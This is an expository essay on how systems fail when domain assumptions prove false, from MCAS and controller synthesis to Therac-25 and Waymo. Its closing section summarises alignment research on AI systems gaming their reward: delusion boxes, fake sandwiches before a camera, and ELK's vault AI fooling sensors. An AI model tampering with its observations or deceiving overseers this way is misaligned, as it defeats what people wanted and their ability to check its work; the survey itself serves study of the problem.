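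The alternative is to rely on the pilots for less. After the accidents, Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer so far that pilots can't overcome it with the column. Boeing said the changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again". That is a strong claim, since both sensors can be wrong and still agree. But it is much easier to predict how a pilot will counter one limited movement than how a pilot will diagnose a fault while MCAS keeps activating.

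### Controllers that block their surroundings

Nobody at Boeing meant MCAS to overload the pilots it depended on. Software that designs controllers automatically can routinely produce controllers that make their own assumptions false, because this is often the easiest way to satisfy the formula the software was given.

In reactive synthesis, engineers write a formula A for what they assume about the environment and a formula G for what the system must achieve. A synthesis tool then searches for a controller that makes A ⇒ G true however the environment behaves. It treats the search as a game in which the environment and the controller take turns, and a solution is a strategy with which the controller always wins.

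Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, illustrate what can go wrong with a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze of six cells:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | robot's goal | passage | obstacle's goal |
| Lower row | obstacle's goal; obstacle starts here | passage | robot's goal; robot starts here |

Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so the only way between the rows is through the middle. The obstacle moves first, then the robot, each by at most one cell and never into an occupied one. G requires the robot to visit both its goals infinitely often. An obstacle that stayed in the middle forever would make this impossible, so the engineers assume that the obstacle is another robot with its own two goals. A is the assumption that the obstacle also visits both of its goals infinitely often.

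A sensible robot waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, steps into the lower middle cell, and waits there until the obstacle reaches the upper right. It then moves up and left to its own goal, and returns in the same way.

The synthesis tool slugs found a different strategy. Once the obstacle has moved to the upper row, the robot goes to the lower left cell, which is one of the obstacle's goals, and stays there forever. If the obstacle doesn't move at the start, the robot steps into the lower middle cell and stays there, which shuts the obstacle in its corner. The robot never reaches the upper left cell, but it has still satisfied the formula:

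| What happens | A | G | A ⇒ G |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensible robot, and an obstacle that makes its rounds | true | true | true |
| The sensible robot, and an obstacle that breaks down in the passage | false | false | true |
| The robot from slugs | false | false | true |

The implication is vacuously true in the last two rows. The engineers wanted this in the second row, because the robot isn't at fault when an obstacle breaks down. In the third row the robot prevented the obstacle from making its rounds, but the formula doesn't distinguish the two cases. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) treats "Be Correct" and "Cooperate" as separate goals, and traditional synthesis meets only the first. "Be Correct" means fulfilling the guarantees whenever the environment fulfils the assumptions, and "Cooperate" means allowing or helping the environment to fulfil them where possible.

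Majumdar and his co-authors also require a strategy to be *non-conflicting*. After any finite sequence of moves the strategy allows, the environment must still have some way to continue that satisfies its liveness assumptions (those about what must keep happening). The robot that sits on the obstacle's goal breaks this rule as soon as it settles there. With a non-conflicting strategy, an obstacle that makes its rounds whenever it can will make A true, and G then follows.

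Engineers can't get the same effect by adding another clause to A or G, because those formulas describe single sequences of events, while non-conflictingness depends on what else could have happened. Suppose a log shows a game cycling forever through the same three positions. The controller is not at fault if the environment could have left the cycle and met its assumptions, but if there was no way out, the controller had trapped it. The log is the same in both cases, so engineers have to examine the strategy to tell them apart.

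The ordinary algorithm for this class of formulas, called GR(1), finds the winning positions with three nested loops, each of which repeats until the set it is calculating stops changing. It lumps together positions from which the robot can force its way to its own goal and positions from which it can merely keep the obstacle away from one of the obstacle's goals. A fourth loop separates them. In theory the cost of the symbolic version, which handles whole sets of positions at once, grows at the same rate as before. In the maze tests, the new algorithm ran about ten times slower and produced much larger strategies:

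| Maze (columns × rows) | Ordinary algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Every strategy in the middle column works by blocking the obstacle, so its small size is no advantage. For a fairer comparison, Majumdar and colleagues made blocking impossible by letting the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot. In the 3 × 20 maze, the ordinary algorithm then needed 3,926 states and 37 seconds, against 6,000 states and 163 seconds for the new one, so most of the extra size there comes from the robot actually carrying out its task. In the 63 × 2 maze, however, the ordinary algorithm needed only 4,938 states against 15,465, so most of the extra size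 there comes from the new algorithm tracking the obstacle's goals as well as the robot's.

The remedy also assumes that the environment is "maximally flexible". Suppose the obstacle runs on a battery and has to return to the lower left to recharge before it can go to the upper right. The sensible robot, waiting in the lower middle cell, would block its way. The strategy counts as non-conflicting only because the formulas don't mention the battery.

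Engineers can also deal with the problem before synthesis. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a check for positions from which the system could falsify its safety assumptions, which would alert a designer to some of these loopholes. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) considers "ensurable" assumptions, those that no strategy of the controller can falsify. The obstacle that jumps over the robot satisfies such an assumption. But engineers can write an ensurable assumption into W only if it is true. If the real obstacle can't jump, they still need a strategy that leaves it room.

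### Predictions that change what they predict

When a bank uses a statistical model to decide on loans, the model's predictions can affect whether customers default. If the model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Performative Prediction*, and call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The effect gives the bank a reason to doubt its usual assumption that future customers will behave like the ones in its records, whichever model it uses.

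They replace the bank's assumption with a function. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of customers and outcomes that results when the bank uses that model. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about a case Z. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that it brings about itself:

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

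Retraining a stable model on new data gives the same model again.

In the simplest case all the applicants look alike, and the model is a single number p, the predicted probability of default. Suppose that 8 per cent would default at the lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds a fifth of a point. The actual default rate is then:

d(p) = 0.08 + 0.2p

Let y be 1 if a customer defaults and 0 otherwise, and let the loss be (y − p)². On any fixed set of customers, the best prediction is their default rate, so each retraining replaces p with d(p). Starting from p = 0, the bank gets 0.08, then 0.096, 0.0992 and 0.09984. The predictions approach 0.1, which is stable because predicting 0.1 leads to a default rate of 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1.

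A different prediction has the lowest loss once the bank takes its own influence into account. The expected loss is then d(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − d(p))p², which simplifies to 0.08 + 0.04p + 0.6p². This is 0.09 at the stable prediction but 0.08 at p = 0. The *performatively optimal* model therefore predicts that nobody will default, although 8 per cent do. It scores better because the low interest rate prevents some defaults, which makes the outcomes more uniform and easier to predict. Perdomo and his co-authors likewise find, in an example with a biased coin, that the stable and optimal predictions coincide only if predicting has no effect on the coin.

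Retraining worked for the bank because its gap from 0.1 shrank to a fifth each time. The general condition depends on three constants:

- ε is the sensitivity of the world. If the parameters change by some distance, the distribution of the data shifts by at most ε times that distance.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss, which must be greater than zero.

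If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining gap by at most εβ/γ. For the bank, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so the theorem gives the same factor of a fifth. The theorem assumes unlimited data. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove only that the model ends up close to the stable point, and they need the stricter condition ε < γ/(2β).

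Retraining can fail when people respond more strongly. Suppose an app forecasts a traffic jam with probability p, and drivers react by avoiding or taking the road, which makes the actual probability 1 − p. Here ε is 1, so the condition narrowly fails. A forecast of 0.2 leads to jams 80 per cent of the time, so retraining changes the forecast to 0.8. That forecast leads to jams 20 per cent of the time, so retraining changes it back to 0.2, and the forecasts alternate forever. A stable forecast of 0.5 exists, but retraining never reaches it. If all drivers avoid the road when the forecast is at least 0.5 and take it otherwise, no stable forecast exists.

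Slower retraining can help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a method that penalizes large jumps between successive versions of a model. If the traffic app moved only halfway from its old forecast of 0.2 to the observed 0.8, it would reach 0.5 in one step. Researchers have also applied the theory to generative models trained partly on their own output. Another review, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), reports a proof that retraining these models converges if the amount of generated data is small enough.

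All these results assume that D itself stays the same, so that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. This is an assumption about people, and it has the same weaknesses as the assumptions about people made for the 737 MAX. Drivers may stop consulting the app after getting stuck in several jams it didn't forecast, which would change D.

Even when D is fixed, a stable model's influence may not show in the records. Imagine a second bank, where 10 per cent of customers default whatever interest rate they pay. Its predictions and records are the same as the first bank's at the stable point, so no analysis of those records can tell the two apart. Each bank could find out which kind it is only by charging some customers a different rate and seeing whether fewer of them default. Both banks meet a requirement that the forecast be accurate, but the first fails a requirement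 that the forecast not push anyone into default, because a fifth of its defaults would not have happened at the lowest rate.

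## Finding, recording and monitoring domain assumptions

After most of these failures, investigators could state the false assumption in a sentence. Engineers have methods for finding domain assumptions before an accident, recording them, and noticing when they stop being true. These methods take time and money, so their value depends on how much trouble wrong assumptions cause.

### How often domain knowledge is at fault

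In 1993 Robyn Lutz, a software researcher at JPL, analysed 387 errors found while testing software for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft came most often from written requirements that didn't match what the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system. Her data cover only two projects and only errors that testing exposed. They exclude errors that testing missed because testers and programmers worked from the same incomplete document, as later happened on Mars Polar Lander.

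Accident records also support this. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009), Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT and Michael Jackson's son, cites Donald MacKenzie's study of fatal accidents attributed to software. MacKenzie found that investigators named coding errors as a cause only 3 per cent of the time. Problems with requirements and usability were far more common. The other 97 per cent can't all be attributed to false domain assumptions, because it includes usability problems such as confusing screens. Daniel Jackson also complains that no government agency has the job of recording fatal accidents involving software, and that accident reports rarely contain enough detail to draw general lessons.

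Research on domain knowledge has concentrated on building tools. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (Araújo, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) covers 75 papers, selected from 289 found by a database search and another 1,687 found by following citations. Forty-six of the selected papers offer a method, a technique and a tool together. None of the study's eight research questions concerns how many defects the tools prevent. The study covers only leading journals and conferences, and Araújo and colleagues took publication there as sufficient evidence of quality. The evidence that domain knowledge matters is fairly good, but it gives no reliable figure for how many failures better domain knowledge would prevent.

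### Obstacle analysis

First drafts of requirements tend to describe a world in which everyone behaves and nothing breaks. Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, set out a way to correct this by looking for *obstacles*, conditions under which a goal or an assumption fails. Let G be the goal or assumption, and Dom the facts that engineers know about the domain. With ¬ for "not", O is an obstacle to G if:

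- O ∧ Dom ⇒ ¬G
- O and Dom can be true together

The second condition excludes impossible events, which would otherwise count by vacuous truth.

Van Lamsweerde's tribute to Michael Jackson works through an example, a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the driver wants to set off. The controller can't detect what the driver wants, but it can detect that the engine is speeding up. Its designers therefore rely on a chain of three equivalences:

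- The brake comes off if and only if the engine speeds up.
- The engine speeds up if and only if someone presses the accelerator.
- Someone presses the accelerator if and only if the driver wants to set off.

Together these imply that the brake comes off exactly when the driver wants it to. To test the second link, write M for "the engine speeds up" and P for "someone presses the accelerator". The analysis has four steps:

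1. *Negate the assumption.* M ⇔ P is false if the engine speeds up without the pedal (M ∧ ¬P), or if someone presses the pedal and the engine doesn't respond (P ∧ ¬M).
2. *Look for conditions that would make the negation true.* An engine speeds up when the air conditioner starts. If A stands for that event, then A ⇒ M, so A ∧ ¬P implies M ∧ ¬P.
3. *Rate the obstacle.* This one is very likely on hot days. It is also critical, since the brake could come off while the car is standing on a hill.
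4. *Resolve it.* Van Lamsweerde suggests either releasing the brake only if the engine speeds up and the air conditioner is not responsible, or ignoring engine speed and giving the driver a button or a voice command.

Each solution needs a fresh analysis. The first requires a signal from the air conditioner, which widens the interface. It also introduces an obstacle, because the brake may stay on if the driver presses the accelerator just as the air conditioner starts. The button avoids both problems, but it relies on drivers to press it when they want to leave and at no other time. The third link in the chain also has an obstacle, because people sometimes press the accelerator of a parked car to warm up the engine.

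Michael Jackson advised engineers to describe only the subject matter of the problem, but van Lamsweerde points out that here they have to look further, because air conditioning seems unrelated to handbrakes. The second step succeeded only because somebody knew that an air conditioner affects engine speed and had written it down. Even when nobody has, negating the assumption produces a useful question. A mechanic asked what could go wrong with a handbrake controller might not think of air conditioning, but would probably mention it if asked what else makes an engine speed up.

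### When a list of obstacles is complete

Van Lamsweerde and Letier call a set of obstacles *domain-complete* if G must hold whenever none of them occurs:

¬O₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Oₙ ∧ Dom ⇒ G

Their example is the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn whenever it is moving on the runway. Suppose the engineers know that wheels can turn only if they are down, nothing is blocking them, and the aircraft isn't aquaplaning. This gives three obstacles: wheels still up, blocked wheels and aquaplaning. The list is complete only if the engineers also know that nothing else can stop the wheels of a moving aircraft from turning.

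That last piece of knowledge is itself a domain assumption. An analyst who had never heard of aquaplaning might believe that wheels always turn when they are down and unblocked, list only two obstacles, and prove that the list is complete. The proof would be valid, but it would rely on a false statement in Dom.

Checklists help when analysts lack domain facts. For any goal that depends on information, van Lamsweerde and Letier tell analysts to consider whether the information could be missing, late or wrong. Wrong information includes data that are out of date when used and numbers read in the wrong units. An analyst who checked Polar Lander's touchdown flag for out-of-date data would have had to ask how old a stored signal could be when the engines were allowed to stop, even without knowing that unfolding legs can trip a sensor.

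### Resolving obstacles

Designers can sometimes make an obstacle impossible. In an ambulance service, a crew might take a different vehicle from the one the dispatching system chose, because the order they receive at the station includes the location of the incident. Van Lamsweerde and Letier propose leaving the location out of the order and displaying it on a terminal inside the chosen ambulance.

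Other obstacles can only be made rarer, as when libraries fine people for returning books late. Designers can also accept that an obstacle will occur and protect a more important goal. For example, a mine's designers may want to limit the flow of water, but if the mine floods anyway, an alarm can warn the miners to leave before they drown. If an obstacle does little harm, it may be sensible to do nothing.

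Van Lamsweerde and Letier tested their method on the London Ambulance Service's dispatching system, which failed in October 1992 and again in November. They reconstructed the system's goals from the inquiry report, derived obstacles, and compared these with what had gone wrong. The obstacles covered the problems that occurred in both failures, along with many that could have occurred but didn't. This evidence is limited because they took their goals and domain facts from a report written to explain those failures. A long list of obstacles is also more likely to include whatever goes wrong, and a team working before the failures would have had to decide which obstacles to spend money on.

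Some evidence comes from ordinary projects. By 2004, a company spun off from van Lamsweerde's university had used the wider method, which includes obstacle analysis, in about 20 industrial projects. Medium-sized projects took 3 to 8 person-months. Van Lamsweerde reports in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2004) that asking what could go wrong had uncovered missing requirements in many of the projects, and that clients considered the resulting documents much better than any they had seen before. He also acknowledges that the benefits of such methods are hard to measure. He was judging a method he invented, and nobody ran the same projects without it for comparison.

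### Writing assumptions down

Ariane's developers had a reason for leaving the horizontal bias unprotected, but nobody could find it in the source code. Daniel Jackson wants developers to produce a *dependability case* along with the software. This is in effect a written satisfaction argument with its evidence, and an outsider should be able to check it without filling any gaps. His article is based on an American study, the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), which gives the rule of thumb that reviewing the case should cost no more than a tenth as much as constructing it.

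If the case doesn't justify an assumption, it has to make clear who is responsible for that assumption. For example, the organization that uses a system may have to train its staff to follow a procedure, and the maker of a compiler has to show that the compiler translates programs correctly. When a company sells a product to anyone who wants it, the assumptions become disclaimers, such as a warning that an infusion pump may fail under water.

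For the heart monitor, such a record might look like this, with invented entries:

| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Valid while |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stopped heart takes the sound below the threshold | recordings from patients on this ward | manufacturer | no ventilator runs near the bed |
| A nurse can always hear the buzzer | a walk round the ward at night with the buzzer on | ward manager | the rota keeps a nurse on the ward |
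| Nurses respond when they hear it | response times from the last three months | head nurse | false alarms stay below two a night |

The last column is the most useful when circumstances change. If the hospital wants to move the monitor to intensive care, the first row shows that it needs to consider ventilators first. The monitor itself can make the assumption in the third row false, so the head nurse needs to know the number of false alarms each night. A record also has to link each assumption to the parts of the specification that depend on it, so that engineers know what to change if the assumption fails.

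Adding an assumption is a tempting way to fill a gap in a satisfaction argument, because it takes developers no effort and gives the work to somebody else. Daniel Jackson regards an assumption as suspect if developers make it only to simplify their case and nobody else is better placed to justify it.

Like Michael Jackson, he wants developers to state what matters in terms of the world, such as the dose a radiotherapy patient receives. This makes the argument longer than one about the program's calculations, because it has to cover the beam, the equipment and the patient's position. But at each additional step, someone has to write down an assumption that the shorter argument would have left out.

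People can write down every assumption they notice and still miss those built into their methods of reasoning. Daniel Jackson gives the example of binary search, a standard way to find an entry in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the answer, and repeats. To find the middle, it adds the positions of the two ends and divides by two. Computer scientists had proved the algorithm correct, and a generation of programmers relied on it. Then someone reported a bug in the version used in Sun's Java library. If a list is long enough, the sum of the two positions exceeds the largest integer the computer can store. For 32-bit integers, this can happen once a list has more than about a billion entries.

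The proof assumed that integers never overflow. That was reasonable when computers didn't have enough memory for a list long enough to cause an overflow, and nobody needed to mention it because ordinary arithmetic has no largest number. As with Ariane 5, a change outside the program made the assumption false.

### Calculating how far the world may deviate

Engineers can also calculate how different the environment may be from what they expected before a requirement fails. Eunsuk Kang of Carnegie Mellon University has worked on this with several groups of researchers. In one of these papers, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, describe the environment E as a diagram of states, with arrows for the actions that lead from one state to another. C is the machine and P is a safety property, which says that something bad never happens.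 A deviation d is a set of extra arrows, and E_d is the environment with those arrows added. The machine is *robust* against d if:

E_d ∥ C ⊨ P

Here ∥ means that the environment and the machine run together, and ⊨ means that everything they can then do satisfies P. The machine's overall robustness, Δ, is the set of the largest deviations it can withstand. Engineers can exclude deviations they think are physically impossible. They don't need to consider removing arrows, because a system that is safe whatever happens stays safe if fewer things can happen.

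Meira-Góes and colleagues applied this to the Therac-25, the radiotherapy machine that killed several patients with overdoses, and to its predecessor, the Therac-20. In the expected procedure, a nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses Enter, waits for the message "beam ready", and types "b" to fire. P requires that the machine never fire an X-ray beam unless a component called the flattener is in place. Ordinary verification shows that both machines satisfy P if nurses follow the procedure.

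The calculation showed that the Therac-20 was strictly more robust than the Therac-25. Suppose a nurse types "e" by mistake, goes back with the arrow key and types "x". If the nurse then presses Enter and fires the beam quickly, the Therac-25 can deliver it before the flattener has rotated into place. The Therac-20 has a hardware interlock that prevents this. Manufacturers considered such interlocks expensive and left them out of the later machine. Meira-Góes and colleagues then changed the Therac-25's terminal in their model so that it ignored all keys between "beam ready" and the flattener's arrival. The tool calculated that the new design was exactly as robust as the Therac-20.

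Michael Jackson attributed the Therac-25 accidents to programming errors, while this analysis describes the same fault as a reliance on nurses never correcting a mistake quickly. Both descriptions are accurate. If a team had written down "nurses type the commands in this order" as a domain assumption, they would have had good reason to doubt it, because people often mistype.

One of the calculation's two main limits is the computing time it needs. An environment with four states and two actions has 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 possible arrows. If four are already in the diagram, the other 28 form 2²⁸ different sets, or about 268 million. Meira-Góes and colleagues avoid checking every set by adding all the arrows at once and then working out which to remove, but in the worst case the time still grows exponentially.

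The other limit is that the tool models deviations only as new arrows between existing states in the diagram, labelled with existing actions. It can represent a nurse who presses the right keys in the wrong order, but not a patient who moves, unless someone has included the patient. The researchers also built their Therac model from published descriptions of the accidents, so they knew which keys and components to include.

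### Learned controllers

An exact calculation isn't feasible for controllers that learn by trial and error in a simulator. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the differences between simulator and reality with a few numbers. In one example, a simulated car has to drive between two boundaries without going too fast. One number sets how strongly the car responds to steering commands, and another does the same for speed commands. The controller is safe with the values it trained on, but with certain others the car swerves across a boundary.

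Ideally, engineers would know every combination of values that the controller can tolerate. Zhang and colleagues instead search for the smallest change from the expected values that leads the car to break a safety rule, because small changes are more likely in practice. An outer search proposes changes. For each one, an inner search looks for a drive that breaks the rule, using the margin of safety as a guide. If the car must stay within 1 metre of the centre line and strays by 0.8 metres, the margin is 0.2 metres, and the inner search looks for a drive that reduces it below zero.

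Engineers can use a violation found this way to decide where to retrain the controller, or which values a monitor should watch for on the road. Finding no violation is much weaker evidence, since the search may have missed one. The engineers also choose which numbers the search can vary, so a search that changes only steering and speed won't reveal what happens when a sensor gets dirty. The smallest change is also not always the most likely, because steering may rarely vary while speed varies every day.

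### Monitoring in operation

Van Lamsweerde gives "handbrakes are never used below −50°" as an example of an assumption that may not always hold. A car with a thermometer can check this continuously. The heart monitor can't detect whether a nurse is in earshot, but the hospital can fit a button for nurses to press when they arrive at the bed. If nobody presses it within a minute of the buzzer sounding, the monitor can call someone else. The button reveals when nobody has come, though it doesn't prove that a nurse was in earshot beforehand.

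Makers of driverless cars put many of their assumptions into an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they designed the car to drive itself. These may include particular streets, speeds, kinds of weather and times of day. A car that can drive with nobody at the wheel must be able to stop safely if it leaves this domain. Its sensors therefore have to detect that it has left, which is easier when the cause is heavy rain than when it is a police officer's unusual hand signals.

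ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera fails to recognize an unusual object. It distinguishes known from unknown scenarios, and hazardous from harmless ones. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones, and keep looking once the cars are on the road, though they can never show that none remain. If a hazardous condition occurs on one journey in 1,000, a trial of 100 independent journeys has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

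Longer trials help if they resemble later use. Daniel Jackson notes that developers need about 5,000 tests without a failure to claim, with 99 per cent confidence, that a system fails on no more than one input in 1,000. This calculation relies on another domain assumption, that the test inputs are typical of those the system will receive, so 5,000 successful nights on a quiet ward would be little evidence of how the system would perform in intensive care.

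A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed an assumption of this kind. It put out traffic lights across much of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street and added to the congestion. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. During the power cut, there were so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller.

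Waymo had planned for a dark traffic light, and many of its cars got through the junctions without trouble. It had not planned for hundreds of lights going dark at once. A remote team can be small if requests arrive independently, but a power cut makes them arrive together. Ariane's designers similarly assumed that their two inertial units would fail independently. A monitor inside each car would not have helped much, because the only unusual thing it could have detected was one dark light.

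### Assumptions nobody thinks to list

One objection to all these methods is that the dangerous assumptions are the ones nobody thinks of. Obstacle analysis depends on known facts about the domain, records contain only what people have noticed, and the robustness calculation covers only what is in its diagram. A long, careful list may even do harm if managers assume it is complete.

The accidents described earlier only partly support this objection. Engineers on Mars Polar Lander knew that unfolding legs could trip the sensors. The Ariane partners had the new trajectory and deliberately left it out of the specification. Everyone at Thule knew that the moon rises. In each case people knew the necessary fact, but nobody connected it with the assumption it contradicted. Negating an assumption and asking people who know the domain about the result is a reasonable way to make that connection.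 It can't help with facts that nobody knows, and it depends on asking the right people.

Engineers also need protection against wrong assumptions that nobody has listed. One option is to monitor the requirement as well as the assumptions. The hospital can review every cardiac arrest on the ward and check whether a nurse received a warning in time. Because the review starts from what happened to the patient, it would expose a noisy ventilator, a deaf nurse or a cause that nobody had imagined. However, the hospital may not discover the problem until a patient dies. It may learn sooner by reviewing near misses, such as arrests that a passing doctor noticed first.

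Safety margins also protect against causes that nobody has listed, as long as those causes affect the quantity the margin covers. By Leyman's estimate, another 400 m of runway would have been enough for the aircraft at Warsaw, whether it needed the extra distance because of the tailwind, the wet surface or the late braking. But no margin of this kind would have saved Polar Lander, because a larger fuel tank would not have protected it against a false touchdown signal.

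The remaining option is to design the system to do little harm when it fails, which requires a safe state that it can reach. A driverless car can usually stop, but a rocket that has just left the ground can't. Ariane's fallback, which was to shut down a faulty inertial unit, also relied on a false assumption.

A fallback therefore needs the same scrutiny as the normal design. For a driverless car, the assumption to negate is "it is safe to stop here", which is false on a railway crossing, in front of a fire station, and in a street where dozens of other cars have stopped for the same reason.

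## AI systems rewarded for signals instead of outcomes

Most of the engineers described so far specified how a machine should behave and then checked whether it did. Developers of a learning system instead choose a score, and a training program searches for behaviour that scores well. In reinforcement learning, the system tries an action, and the program calculates a number called the reward and adjusts the system to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

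The program can calculate a reward only from what it can record, such as a camera picture, a click or the result of a software test. The reward therefore depends on the interface, while what the developers want is usually in the world. Suppose a hospital trains a new heart monitor by giving it a point for every hour the sound at the sensor stays above the threshold. The hospital hopes the monitor will learn to call a nurse while a weakening heart can still recover. But if the sensor picks up the monitor's buzzer, the monitor can earn every point by buzzing all night. Programmers could not implement "the sound never falls below the threshold" when only the patient controlled the sound, but a trained machine may learn to control it too.

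Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have described this problem under several other names.

### Altered observations

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined an agent with a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets the agent change its observations before it receives them. If oᵉ is what the surroundings send and o is what the agent receives, then:

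o = d(oᵉ)

Here d is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At first, d passes everything on unchanged.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observation, so it can program the box to deliver a constant reward of 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has the box but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which allows for perfect rewards if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is 2/3.

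An agent built to reach a goal has the same incentive if its test for success refers only to observations, because it can feed itself the shortest sequence that passes. An agent built to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. Ring and Orseau found that only an agent built to gain knowledge avoids constant use of the box, since it learns nothing from its own output. Such an agent would not help a hospital much, because seeking knowledge in general gives it no particular reason to keep patients' hearts beating.

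The designers' domain assumption is that d leaves observations unchanged. The agent can make this false, as the robot did when it blocked the obstacle in its maze. But these agents are idealized, and no computer could run them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) also points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, despite their formal notation. The arguments show what the agent has an incentive to do, but not what a real system will learn.

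Hibbard proposed defining success by the agent's model of its surroundings, not by its observations. An agent that knows it has put a picture in front of its camera then gains nothing by doing so. He acknowledged in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that this requires an accurate model. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. In the reference model's terms, Hibbard writes the requirement R into the machine as a statement about the machine's model, and the domain assumption is that this model matches the world.

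### Goals in the environment

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "environmental goal" to mean a goal about the state of the world rather than the system's sensory data. In its example, developers want a system to put food in a room. They train it with a camera, a set of scales and a person who presses a button when they see food. A sandwich produces the right picture, the right weight and a press of the button, but an object that only looks and weighs like a sandwich could produce the same training data.

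Taylor and her co-authors try to define a score that does. Let G be a state of the world in which there is certainly a sandwich, because a person has just put one there. Let φ be a function that summarizes any state S as a short list of numbers. The score is highest when the summary of S is close to that of G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

They compare three states:

- In state A, there is a sandwich in the room.
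- In state B, the system has put a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock on the scales, and has tricked the person into pressing the button.
- In state C, the system has connected itself to a delusion box that simulates the room with the sandwich.

A and B look the same at first, but if the system moves the camera in B, it will see the edge of the photograph. A summary chosen to predict future observations would therefore probably distinguish them. It could not distinguish A from C, which look the same at the interface because the simulation responds to every action as the real room would.

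Taylor and colleagues suggest using the past to solve this, but leave the details for later work. Just before entering the simulation, the system could still have turned back and seen an empty table. If φ can change only slowly, its summary of C must stay close to its summary of the moment before, and therefore far from its summary of A. But a real sandwich can also arrive quickly, so the limit on φ would have to allow that change while preventing the one that comes from entering the simulation.

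Taylor and colleagues also discuss *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), which distinguishes an "inner" reward from the reward the agent observes after any tampering. The paper shows that in some cases an agent can treat its reward as evidence about what is valuable, rather than as the thing to maximize. Taylor and colleagues write that this leaves open how to represent the state of the world and which values the agent should consider possible.

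*Environmental goals*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, describes a failure similar to the reuse of software on Ariane 5. The goal is an apricot on a plate, and a person rewards the agent on seeing one. During training, the agent cannot produce wax imitations, so it is rewarded exactly when a real apricot is on the plate. Later the agent can do more, and a wax apricot turns out to be easier to obtain than a real one. The assumption that whatever looks like an apricot is real held in training but is now false, because the agent has gained new abilities, even though nobody has moved it to a new place.

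### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains the best-known formulation of this problem. It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system operates complicated machinery to protect a diamond from thieves. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed plan and predicts what a camera will show. People judge the predicted video, and the system carries out the plan with the best-looking result. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while the camera keeps showing it.

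Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. They also think it would be dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes getting the answer from the predictor instead. To predict correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must in some sense have taken the tampering into account. The paper therefore proposes training a "reporter", an addition to the predictor that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. It would be trained on simple cases in which people know the answer.

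Two reporters could give the same answers to all these training examples. The *direct translator* answers from the predictor's information about the room, while the *human simulator* gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the video would fool a person, which never happens in the training examples, so training doesn't favor the direct translator. If people label some examples wrongly, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

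The vault differs from the ward with the noisy ventilator in that, if the system arranged the theft itself, the interface record includes the commands it sent to the machinery, which differ from those that would have kept the diamond safe. People can't interpret this evidence, but an honest reporter would interpret it for them. The reporter could not help if a thief replaced the diamond without affecting any sensor, since the predictor would have no information about that either. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes ARC's later attempt to tell whether the diamond will really stay or will only appear to, based on how the predictor arrives at its prediction.

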